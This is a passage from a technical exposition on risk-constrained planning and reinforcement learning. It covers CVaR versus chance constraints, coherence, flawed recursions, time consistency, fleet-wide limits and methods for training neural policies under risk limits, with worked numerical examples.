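CVaR adds nothing when all harm is equally bad. Let *C* be 1 if a run reaches a bad state, which happens with probability *p*, and 0 otherwise. For *v* between 0 and 1, the expression to minimise is

*v* + *p*(1 − *v*)/ε.

This is a straight line in *v*, so its minimum is at one of the two ends. It equals *p*/ε at *v* = 0 and 1 at *v* = 1. Hence

CVaR(*C*) = min(1, *p*/ε).

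For the delivery agent with ε = 0.05, always taking the slow route gives a CVaR of 0.010/0.05 = 0.2. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0.5 is the same as requiring a crash probability of at most 0.025. An engineer could set that limit directly and solve the problem with the linear program for a joint chance constraint. CVaR is also less informative than the crash probability for unsafe policies, because it is 1 whenever that probability is 0.05 or more. Always taking the fast route, which has a crash probability of 0.183, therefore has the same CVaR as a policy that always crashes.

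CVaR is therefore useful only when harms differ in size, and it requires someone to put a number on each harm, whereas a chance constraint requires only a judgement of whether each outcome is over the limit. CVaR can depend heavily on the number given to the rarest and worst outcome. If the specification listed the loss of 1,000 as 2,000, the second policy's CVaR would rise from 206 to 406, while its probability of violation would stay the same.

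### Combining risks

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures that have all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- If one loss is never smaller than another, its risk is not smaller either.
- Adding a fixed loss *k* to every outcome raises the risk by *k*.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
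- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent jobs each have a loss of 10 with probability 0.04. At ε = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078, so together they have a VaR of 10. This is Huemer's objection to thresholds in financial terms, since each job alone is within the 0.05 threshold but the two together exceed it.

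*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) points out that CVaR is coherent. In the same example, each job has a CVaR of 8 and the pair has a CVaR of 10.3, which is less than the sum of 16. An operator with ten agents can therefore keep the CVaR of the fleet's total loss at or below *d* by limiting each agent's CVaR to *d*/10, even if the agents' failures are correlated. The operator has to divide the limit this way because ten agents that each have a CVaR of *d* could have a combined CVaR of 10*d*.

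### CVaR as a worst case over wrong models

CVaR is also the answer to a question about errors in the probabilities. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor from 0 to 1/ε, provided that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The highest expected loss that the adversary can bring about is the CVaR:

CVaR(*C*) = max { E[*mC*] : 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 1/ε, E[*m*] = 1 }.

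With ε = 0.05, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 20. Against the second policy, it raises the probability of losing 1,000 from 0.01 to 0.20 and the probability of losing 10 from 0.03 to 0.60. The remaining probability of no loss is 0.20, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.60 × 10 = 206.

Chow and colleagues applied this idea to model error in MDPs in 2015. According to Carpin and colleagues, they showed that optimising the CVaR of a run's total is equivalent to optimising its worst-case expected value when the transition probabilities may be wrong, with a limit on the error over the whole run. The adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by a factor, but the product of these factors over the run must not exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the adversary can double the probability of four transitions in a run (a product of 16) but not five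 (32).

This protects better against a large error in one place than against small errors everywhere. If each of 100 transitions in a run is 5% more likely than the model assumes, the whole run is about 130 times as likely, far beyond a budget of 20. It also doesn't cover hazards that the model omits. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the factors affect only events with a nonzero probability, so a hazard with zero probability in the model stays at zero.

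### Finding the policy with the lowest CVaR

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula lets a planner split the search for a policy into two parts. The planner fixes *v* and finds the policy with the smallest mean excess over *v*, then repeats this for other values of *v*. The mean excess depends on the total cost of the run, so the state has to include the cost so far or, equivalently, the remaining budget. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) recounts that Bäuerle and Ott used this method for CVaR in 2011.

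Let *w*ₜ(*s*, *r*) be the smallest mean excess that the agent can achieve from state *s* with budget *r* at step *t*, where the budget starts at *v*. Then

*w*ₜ(*s*, *r*) = min over *a* of Σ P(*s*′, *c* | *s*, *a*) · *w*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *r* − *c*).

At the end of the run, *w* is the amount by which the agent has exceeded its budget, or 0 if it has not. The recursion for a chance constraint instead ends with 1 whenever the agent has exceeded its budget, no matter by how much.

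Xu and Mannor's two-step example shows the difference (a first step that costs 0 or 2, then action A for 1 or action B for 0 or 3, with even odds throughout). With ε = 0.5, the search gives:

| *v* | Smallest mean excess | *v* + mean excess / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Always choosing A gives the lowest CVaR, which is 3. The policy with the lowest probability of exceeding a cost of 2 chooses B after a high-cost first step. Its CVaR is 3.5, because a quarter of its runs have a total cost of 5.

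The planner does not need to track how far a run has exceeded its budget. Once the budget is used up, each further unit of cost adds one unit of excess, so the agent should minimise its expected remaining cost. Meggendorfer proves a matching result for runs with no fixed length.

If low CVaR is the only aim, the agent does not need to randomise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which uses the same enlarged state, shows that working backwards from the end yields an optimal deterministic policy. If CVaR is instead a constraint and the agent has another objective, then for a fixed *v* the requirement CVaR(*C*) ≤ *d* becomes a limit of ε(*d* − *v*) on the mean excess. This is an expected-cost constraint on the enlarged state, so the linear program for such constraints applies, and its best policy may be randomised.

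Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example, restated here with costs. A safe plan always costs 5. A risky plan costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The average cost must be at most 4, and the CVaR over the worst 5% must be at most 8. The safe plan fails the first requirement and the risky plan fails the second. An agent that picks the safe plan with probability 0.75 and the risky plan otherwise meets both, with an average of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5.

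Choosing between two plans by coin toss averages their probabilities of violation, but not their CVaRs. Over the worst 20% of runs, the safe plan and the risky plan each have a CVaR of 5, but the coin toss has a CVaR of 6.25. Its worst 20% consists of the 5% of runs that cost 10 and another 15%, from the safe plan, that cost 5. The risky plan's low-cost runs now fall outside the worst 20%, so they no longer bring down the average.

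### A recursion that understates the risk

The accumulated cost can take a continuous range of values with no natural upper limit, and the planner has to repeat the search for each ε. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed avoiding both problems by replacing the budget with a risk level *y*, which starts at ε and always lies between 0 and 1.

The method builds on a correct formula for a fixed policy. From state *s*, the adversary gives each next state *s*′ a factor *m*(*s*′) between 0 and 1/*y*, such that the probabilities still add up to 1. The risk level then changes to *y* · *m*(*s*′). Writing CVaR(*s*, *y*) for the CVaR of the remaining cost,

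CVaR(*s*, *y*) = max over *m* of Σ P(*s*′) · *m*(*s*′) · [ *c* + CVaR(*s*′, *y* · *m*(*s*′)) ].

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues also minimised over actions at every state and risk level. A single calculation would then have given the best policy for every ε, and many later algorithms adopted the method.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the recursion can give the wrong answer. Their counterexample uses rewards, but subtracting each reward from 100 converts it to a cost. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state, the cost is always 90. In the first, the agent can choose a safe action with a cost of 100, or a gamble with a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise. At ε = 0.5, the CVaR is 100 with the safe action and 114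 with the gamble. No policy has a CVaR below 100, but the recursion gives 96.

The error arises because the recursion reverses the order in which the agent and the adversary choose. In the definition of CVaR, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. If the agent commits to the safe action, the adversary puts all the probability on the first state, for an expected cost of 100. If the agent commits to the gamble, the adversary puts a probability of 0.4 on the first state, all of it on runs that cost 150, for an expected cost of 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 90 = 114. In the recursion, the adversary chooses first, so the agent can pick the safe action when the first state's probability is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is higher. The adversary's best choice is then exactly 0.6, for an expected cost of 96. A real agent cannot respond like this, because the adversary's choice is not an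 event it can observe.

A finer grid of risk levels does not fix the problem. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion's value for a policy can understate the CVaR of its cost but never overstate it, so the error can only make a policy look safer than it is. In the example, an engineer with a limit of 98 would wrongly conclude that some policy meets it.

Hau and colleagues confirm that the formula is still exact for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, so engineers can use it to check such a policy however they obtained it. Methods that add the running cost to the state are unaffected, and a similar recursion works for VaR. However, a single policy cannot always be optimal for every ε. Godbout and Durand analyse an MDP in which the best policies for ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive at the same state with the same risk level, but each must take a different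 action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level the user cares about.

### How hard the exact problem is

The computation is easiest when each run has a single cost that depends on the final state it reaches, such as a minor collision or a serious one. Křetínský and Meggendorfer solve this case in polynomial time. The VaR must be one of the costs attached to the final states, so their algorithm tries each one and solves a linear program that picks out the worst fraction ε of runs. The same approach works for the long-run average cost per step. The problem becomes NP-hard if there are several kinds of cost, each with its own CVaR limit.

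Costs that accumulate until the agent reaches a goal are harder. Meggendorfer's two algorithms for this case are exact but take exponential time in the worst case, and he conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. An optimal policy may need exponential memory, because the best action can depend on whether the cost so far already puts the run in the worst ε fraction of runs.

Practical models can be much easier. With ε = 0.1, the faster of the two algorithms took three seconds on a model of the FireWire communication protocol with 138,130 states. It took 221 seconds on a robot-navigation model with only 12,796 states, which the other algorithm, based on linear programming, could not solve within an hour.

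*Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) studies a problem closely related to the mean-excess problem, in which the agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for falling short of a fixed threshold. With a penalty proportional to the shortfall, deciding whether the result exceeds a given bound is PP-hard even for a Markov chain without loops, where there are no choices to make. PP is a class of problems that contains all of NP. The paper's algorithm for MDPs runs in pseudo-polynomial time, so it is practical when the rewards are small whole numbers.

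If costs can also be negative, as when a robot recharges its battery, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if the best CVaR exceeds a given threshold. Piribauer and Baier (2023) show in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that such an algorithm would also solve the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. An algorithm for Positivity would in turn solve the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether such a sequence ever reaches zero. Mathematicians have studied the Skolem problem for almost 90 years without solving it, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026). According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), algorithms are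 known for sequences in which each term depends on at most the previous four, but not for those in which it depends on five or more.

This obstacle applies to runs of unlimited length. With a fixed horizon and whole-number costs, the total can take only finitely many values, and the budget recursion works even when some costs are negative.

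## How optimal policies behave under a risk limit

An optimal policy takes as much risk as the limit allows whenever doing so improves the objective. The constraint limits how often runs may end badly, but it does not determine which runs do or when the agent takes risks. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit and still behave in ways its designers did not want.

### Choosing to fail

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action costs nothing and always leads to a bad state. The other costs 1 and leads to a safe state half the time. The risk limit is 0.75, so a run must end safely with probability at least 0.25.

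Always taking the costly action gives a safety probability of 0.5, which is more than the limit requires, at a cost of 1. The optimal policy instead chooses each of the two actions with probability 0.5, which lowers the safety probability to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the average cost to 0.5. In half of its runs, it takes the other action, which is certain to fail but has zero cost.

Their simulations show the same behaviour. A robot had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area, using as little propulsion as possible and succeeding with probability at least 0.6. In the simplest environment, the standard optimal policy used an average of 0.96 units of propulsion in failed runs and 16.38 in successful ones. In most failed runs the robot stayed near the starting point, so it was lowering its average propulsion use by abandoning some runs. Loosening the safety requirement made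 it abandon runs more often but did not reduce the propulsion used in successful ones.

A robot that stays at the depot does little harm, but an airline that minimises average fuel use has the same incentive to fail, since a flight that crashes early burns little fuel. One fix is to penalise failure. In the one-step example, any penalty above 2 makes the costly action better outright. But someone then has to decide how large the penalty should be, which a chance constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

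Schmid, Miller and colleagues instead minimise the cost of safe runs only. To turn this into a constrained MDP, they add the accumulated cost to the state, make the bad state permanent, and let the controller decide after the last step whether to count the run. A counted run adds its cost to the objective and, if it was safe, adds one unit to a separate safety credit. An uncounted run adds neither. The expected credit must be at least 1 − ε. Cost and credit are both expected values on the enlarged state, so standard methods for expected-cost constraints apply.

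The controller never benefits from counting an unsafe run, because doing so adds cost without helping to meet the risk limit. It also leaves out safe runs above a certain cost. If every safe run had to count, the policy could improve its objective by crashing a run whose cost had become high, so that it no longer counted.

In the simplest environment, the change barely affected the successful runs, whose average cost fell from 16.38 to 16.23. In another environment, the average cost of successful runs fell from 9.21 to 7.04. The robot still used its allowance for failure, but it now did so by taking short cuts past obstacles, so its failures were accidental.

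This raised the average cost over all runs from 9.84 to 12.53 in the simplest environment, because fewer runs failed at low cost. More than one policy can also be optimal. In the one-step example, the coin toss and the policy that always takes the costly action score equally well, because the second can leave half of its safe runs uncounted. Selecting the safer one requires a further optimisation. Tracking the accumulated cost also makes the model much larger, with 225 cost levels for each of 2,500 positions in the simulations.

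Under a limit on average cost, an optimal policy can also choose actions whose expected cost is known to exceed the limit. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call this stochastic self-destruction in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover's expected cost must be at most 5, and driving through a certain tunnel costs 10 if it is rocky and nothing otherwise. A noisy sensor puts the chance of rocks at 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, so the tunnel's expected cost becomes either 8 or 2. The optimal policy enters in both cases, because the average of 8 and 2 meets the limit of 5. In half of its runs, the rover therefore takes on a known expected cost of 8, although another tunnel would keep it within the limit.

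### When the agent takes its risks

In the delivery example, the optimal policy took its fast trips first. That was because the objective counted fast trips and nothing else, and an agent is surest of making a trip if it makes it early. But a crash also forfeits every later delivery. Suppose a completed delivery is worth as much as the time that a fast trip saves. With two fast trips, the order makes the following difference:

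| | Fast trips first | Fast trips last |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Expected fast trips | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Expected completed deliveries | 9.59 | 9.89 |

The probability of a crash is the same in either order, so the limit doesn't determine when the agent takes the fast route. The optimal policy now drives slowly for seven deliveries, takes the fast route on the eighth with probability 0.15, and always takes it on the last two. Leaving the fast route until last is better whenever a completed delivery is worth more than 1/19 of the time saving. An inspector who watched only the first seven deliveries would see the agent drive slowly every time.

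CVaR can produce the opposite pattern. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) simulates an agent that has to get past a lava pit. When the agent minimises the CVaR of the whole run, it takes a riskier route at first and keeps further from the pit later. Its CVaR risk level falls after good luck, which makes it more cautious.

### Plans that look wrong halfway through

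A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage. Policies under a chance or CVaR limit often are not. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with rewards, which becomes the following when each reward is subtracted from 2 to give a cost. With probability 0.9 a run ends at once and costs nothing. Otherwise the agent has to choose between going left, which costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and going right, which always costs 2. With ε = 0.1, the CVaRs are:

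| | Plan to go left | Plan to go right |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the start | 1.3 | 2 |
| CVaR when the choice arrives | 4 | 2 |

At the start, the worst tenth of runs is exactly those that reach the choice, so CVaR is their average cost and going left is better. At the choice, the worst tenth of the runs that go left all cost 4, so an agent that recalculates CVaR there abandons its plan and goes right.

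A chance constraint gives the same reversal. If the loss limit is 3 and ε is 0.05, the agent can plan at the start to go left, which has the lower average cost, because the probability of exceeding the limit is then only 0.01. When the agent reaches the choice, that probability has risen to 0.1, so the constraint forbids going left.

Changing plans can be worse than following either plan throughout. In a simplified version of the rover problem, Ho and colleagues found that the standard policy earned a reward of 12.00. Re-planning after each observation ended the violations but earned only 6.12, because the rover started on a plan it later abandoned. A policy that anticipated the problem earned 10.00 with no violations.

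### Limits fixed at the start

One response is to hold the agent to its original plan. This is well justified when ε is meant to describe how often harm happens over many runs, because the probability at the start determines that frequency. The agent need not be acting against its own standards either. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the reversal comes from choosing a new *v* midway. If *v* stays at its original value of 0, the mean excess at the choice is 1.3 for going left and 2 for going right, so the agent still goes left.

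*Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) makes this case for pension investors, who usually care about a fixed minimum level of final wealth. A policy that resets its threshold at every rebalancing can end up aiming at a very different level. Adjusting the CVaR level can also keep the plan. In the example, the level rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the choice. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of levels is difficult to work out in general.

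A limit fixed at the start gives little protection in states that the agent rarely reaches. If the agent reaches a state with probability 0.01, certain failure there adds only 0.01 to the overall probability of failure. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example of someone who wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the chance of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because such a rare outcome hardly affects the average.

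A limit fixed at the start can also be too strict. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which half of all runs go by chance to a region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other half, the agent can earn $20 a step while spending 10% of its time in bad states, or $10 a step with less exposure. Choosing $20 would make the average across all runs 15%, which is over the limit of 12.5%, so the agent has to accept $10 even though it has already avoided the worse region.

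### Limits that apply from the present state

Alternatively, a designer can require the policy to satisfy a limit from every state it might reach. This rules out recklessness in rare states, but it may leave no policy that meets the limit. In Haviv's example, no policy can keep the first region below 20%, so none can meet a limit of 12.5% there. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only what the agent's decisions control, which would let the agent choose the $20 option.

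Ho and colleagues require that, after every history, the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost stay within the original limit. Across six test problems, a standard planner broke this rule in 36% to 75% of runs, while their algorithm never did. Their algorithm earned slightly less reward in one problem (11.77 against 11.98) and much less in another (6.61 against 10.78).

### Nested risk measures

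A nested risk measure removes the conflict by evaluating risk one step at a time, working backwards from the end. The value of a state is its immediate cost plus the CVaR of the next state's value. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, use such measures as constraints. The agent carries a threshold *r*, and at each step it chooses an action and a new threshold *r*′ for every possible next state, such that

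*c* + CVaR(*r*′) ≤ *r*.

This works like McMahan's risk budgets, with CVaR in place of the average.

The resulting number is not the CVaR of the run's total cost. Shapiro and Li (2026) explain in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the expectation and the worst case always give a whole-run value equal to a nested value of the same kind.

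The difference can be extreme. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that the agent can accept a certain cost of 6 at the start to avoid the whole problem. If it continues instead, it incurs a cost of 7 only after four unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the chance of that cost is 1 in 10,000. Each unlucky step makes up the worst tenth of outcomes at its stage, so the nested CVaR of continuing is 7. The agent therefore accepts the cost of 6, although 90% of runs would have cost nothing.

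*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that nested measures can be much more conservative and are harder to interpret. But they can also be less strict. Gagne and Dayan show that nesting turns a constant hazard *h* per step into *h*/ε, as long as *h* is below ε. With ε = 0.05, the slow delivery agent's crash probability of 0.001 per delivery becomes 0.02. If a crash counts as a loss of 1, the nested CVaR over 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87. The ordinary CVaR is 1, because the actual crash probability of 0.095 exceeds ε. The agent therefore meets a loss limit of 0.9 under the nested measure but not under the ordinary one, so a nested CVaR limit, unlike an ordinary one, does not imply the chance constraint.

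Time consistency alone is also a weak reason to choose a risk measure. Shapiro and Li prove that, under mild conditions, a policy can be made time consistent by constructing suitable later risk measures, provided no other policy is uniformly better. A limit fixed at the start is the most direct way to limit how often harm happens. A second, looser limit from each reachable state can guard against recklessness in rare states.

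### Renewing the allowance

An agent that re-plans can break the limit even if every plan it makes complies. Suppose the delivery agent that counts only fast trips makes a new plan before each delivery, with a fresh risk limit of 0.05 for the deliveries that remain. Every plan starts with a fast trip, so the agent takes the fast route all ten times and crashes with probability 0.183. For the agent that saves its fast trips for last, re-planning raises the crash probability to only 0.057, because it changes nothing except the odds of a fast eighth trip.

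*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) gives a rule that prevents this. Each new plan must be at least as safe, from the current state onwards, as the plan it replaces. The old plan always meets this condition, so the agent always has a permitted plan. After two safe fast trips, the first agent's original plan has a remaining risk of 0.011, so any replacement may have a risk of at most 0.011 instead of 0.05. If the first plan was safer than the limit required, the rule can let later plans take on the difference in risk.

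If an operator allows a 5% risk of violation in each of ten periods, given no earlier violation, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The operator can instead split a single 5% allowance equally across the periods, and the union bound then guarantees that the total risk is at most 5%. Each period gets 0.5% if there are ten, or 0.005% if there are 1,000.

### Many copies of one agent

The expected number of violations also grows with the number of copies, as with the fleet of ten delivery agents. If 100 copies each have a violation probability equal to their risk limit of 0.05, the expected number of violations is five, and if the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.994.

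Copies also share a policy, and may share its random numbers. In the one-step example, copies that randomize independently split roughly evenly between the costly action and certain failure. If they all use the same random seed, every copy chooses certain failure half the time, even though each still meets its limit of 0.75.

An operator can limit the whole fleet's crash probability to ε by giving each of *N* copies a limit of ε/*N*, and this works however the crashes are correlated. But the fleet may be too large for any policy to meet the limit. If crashes are independent and each agent makes ten slow deliveries, the chance of at least one crash is 0.049 for five agents and 0.058 for six, so a fleet of six cannot meet a limit of 0.05.

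A fleet-wide limit on the probability of any crash also brings back the problem of deliberate failure. Once one agent has crashed, further crashes in that run don't count against the limit, so the optimal policy may send all the other agents by the fast route. A limit on the expected number of crashes avoids this because it counts every crash.

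## Training neural policies under risk constraints

Linear programs and budget recursions store a number for every state. A robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings has far too many states for that, so engineers use a neural network that takes the readings as input and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often thousands of them, in small steps. The algorithm usually has to estimate risk from sampled runs.

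### The Lagrangian method

Many training algorithms replace the limit with an adjustable penalty. They maximise

expected reward − λ · (P(violation) − ε),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the method for a simulated car that has to follow another closely without letting the gap fall below a minimum. Each round of training has four steps:

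1. Simulate 4,096 runs of 40 steps with the current network.
2. Estimate the expected reward, and count the share of runs in which the gap became too small.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the amount by which that share exceeds ε, or lower it (but not below zero) if the share is under ε.
4. Change the network's parameters slightly in the direction that most improves the penalised objective.

For a limit on average cost or CVaR, the algorithm estimates that quantity instead of the share of violations.

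The delivery example shows why λ may never settle. The best deterministic policy there switches from three fast trips to two when the penalty for a crash passes the value of 53 fast trips. Suppose each round found the best deterministic policy for the current λ. Three fast trips exceed the risk limit by 0.0154, so a round with three would raise λ by 0.0154 times the learning rate. Two stay 0.0027 below the limit, so a round with two would lower λ by 0.0027 times the learning rate. λ would therefore hover around 53, with three fast trips in about 15% of rounds. The average risk over all rounds would equal the limit of 0.05, but an engineer who stopped at an arbitrary round would have about a 15% chance of keeping a policy that breaks it.

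A real network also needs many updates to respond to a new λ, and this delay makes the swings larger. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the best λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the average cost crosses the budget, even if the cost estimate is exact. The paper adds terms to the objective for λ that make the best λ change continuously with the average cost.

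Strict limits also leave the policy more cautious than it needs to be for many rounds, because λ can rise much faster than it falls. If ε is 0.001 and an untrained policy violates the constraint in half its runs, one round raises λ by 0.499 times the learning rate. Once the policy stops violating the constraint, each round lowers λ by only 0.001 times the learning rate, so undoing that one increase takes 499 rounds.

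Peng and colleagues add a penalty that depends only on the current violation rate, and slow or stop the build-up of λ while that rate is far above the limit. In the car-following task, their policy met the chance constraint and earned more reward than policies trained with a fixed penalty weight or the ordinary Lagrangian method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce the same oscillations. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that if the limit is zero, λ can only rise, so the result depends heavily on λ's starting value.

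### Trust-region updates

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that restricts the choice of policy instead of penalizing violations. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the cost budget and behave much like the current policy. The second condition defines the trust region by requiring the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the old and new action probabilities differ, to be at most δ. CPO needs this condition because its estimates come from runs of the current policy and become unreliable for a very different one.

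Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot the budget *b*:

E[*C*] ≤ *b* + √(2δ) · γκ / (1 − γ)².

Here *C* is the discounted cost of a run, and κ is the most that expected future cost can change, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400κ. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once κ is above about 0.07. The bound also limits only the average cost, not the probability of a high cost.

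When no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail when the budget is zero. Suppose a room offers one rewarding action and one dangerous action. An agent that has tried both can reduce its cost by avoiding the dangerous action or by staying out of the room. CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to enter, so it never learns to go in and act safely every time. Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only part of the largest available cost reduction (75% in their main experiments), so that the update can also improve reward.

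### Counting violations

All these methods need an estimate of the constrained quantity. For a chance constraint, the simplest estimate is the fraction of *n* runs that violate the constraint. This indicator estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. But if the true probability of a violation is ε, the estimate's variance divided by ε² is (1 − ε)/(*n*ε), which is large when violations are rare.

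For the estimate's standard deviation to be 10% of the true value, *n* must be 100(1 − ε)/ε, which is 900 runs for ε = 0.1 and 99,900 for ε = 0.001. The algorithm needs a new estimate whenever the policy changes. With the 4,096 runs Peng and colleagues used, the standard deviation is about 5% of the true value for ε = 0.1 and 49% for ε = 0.001.

The algorithm also has to know which way to change the network. The basic formula for the gradient is

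∇P(violation) = E[ 1{violation} · Σ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ],

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the network assigns to the action taken at step *t*. A run without a violation contributes zero. With ε = 0.001 and 100 runs per update, about 90% of updates would have no violation to learn from.

Mestres and colleagues found that training on the indicator tended to stall, possibly for this reason. They instead used step costs to limit the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to ε, and added a small cost for getting close to the boundary. By the union bound, this limit is enough to satisfy the chance constraint.

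Discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues trained humanoid robots on runs of 500 steps, for which a discount factor of 0.99 would guarantee only that the violation probability is at most about 30ε. They note that a tighter cost limit restores the original guarantee.

Peng and colleagues keep the chance constraint but replace the indicator with a smooth approximation. They then differentiate through a known model of the two cars, so even a safe run shows how a small change in acceleration would have affected the gap. This works only with a differentiable model.

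### Averaging the worst runs

A CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction ε of a batch of runs, so with 1,000 runs and ε = 0.01 it uses ten of them.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) used the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to train policies under such limits. Its algorithm learns *v* along with the policy, raising *v* when more than a fraction ε of runs have a total cost above *v* and lowering it when fewer do. It raises λ when *v* + (mean excess over *v*)/ε is above the loss limit *d*. As in exact planning, the state includes the accumulated cost. The paper also gave a version for chance constraints, and tested its algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on online advertising.

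CVaR estimates from small batches tend to be too low. A policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its runs and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 100 at ε = 0.1. With ten runs, the estimate is the highest cost among them, which is 0 if all ten runs have zero cost. That happens 35% of the time, so the estimate averages 65. One of the methods Tetteh and Fleming tested adjusts λ using the CVaR of the ten latest runs.

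Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network to predict the distribution of future cost from each state and action, so it can estimate CVaR without complete runs. It calculates CVaR as if that distribution were Gaussian. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR of a Gaussian cost is 1.755 standard deviations above its mean. The policy above has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the Gaussian formula would give a CVaR of 63 instead of 100.

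*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and predicts a set of quantiles. But its rule for λ compares the limit with the sum of VaR and the average cost. For the same policy, VaR would be 0 and the average cost 10, so λ could fall while the CVaR was still far above the limit.

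### Cantelli's inequality and Canary

Another approach is to estimate only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a run's cost, to which every run contributes. For any distribution and any *d* above μ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(*C* ≥ *d*) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (*d* − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most ε when

μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ *d*.

At ε = 0.01, the mean must lie at least 9.95 standard deviations below *d*, compared with 2.33 if costs were Gaussian. All three approaches become harder to use as the limit gets stricter:

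| ε | Runs needed to count violations with 10% relative error | Runs that determine CVaR, out of 1,000 | Standard deviations below *d* (Cantelli) | Standard deviations below *d* (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 10 | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.09 |

Some distributions need the full Cantelli margin. The policy that incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of its runs has a mean exactly three standard deviations below 100, which is the margin Cantelli's inequality requires to bound the probability of reaching 100 at 0.1.

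A policy that satisfies the Cantelli condition also has a CVaR of at most *d*. The adversary's factors in the worst-case formula for CVaR have a standard deviation of at most √((1 − ε)/ε), so CVaR is at most μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε), which the condition keeps at or below *d*.

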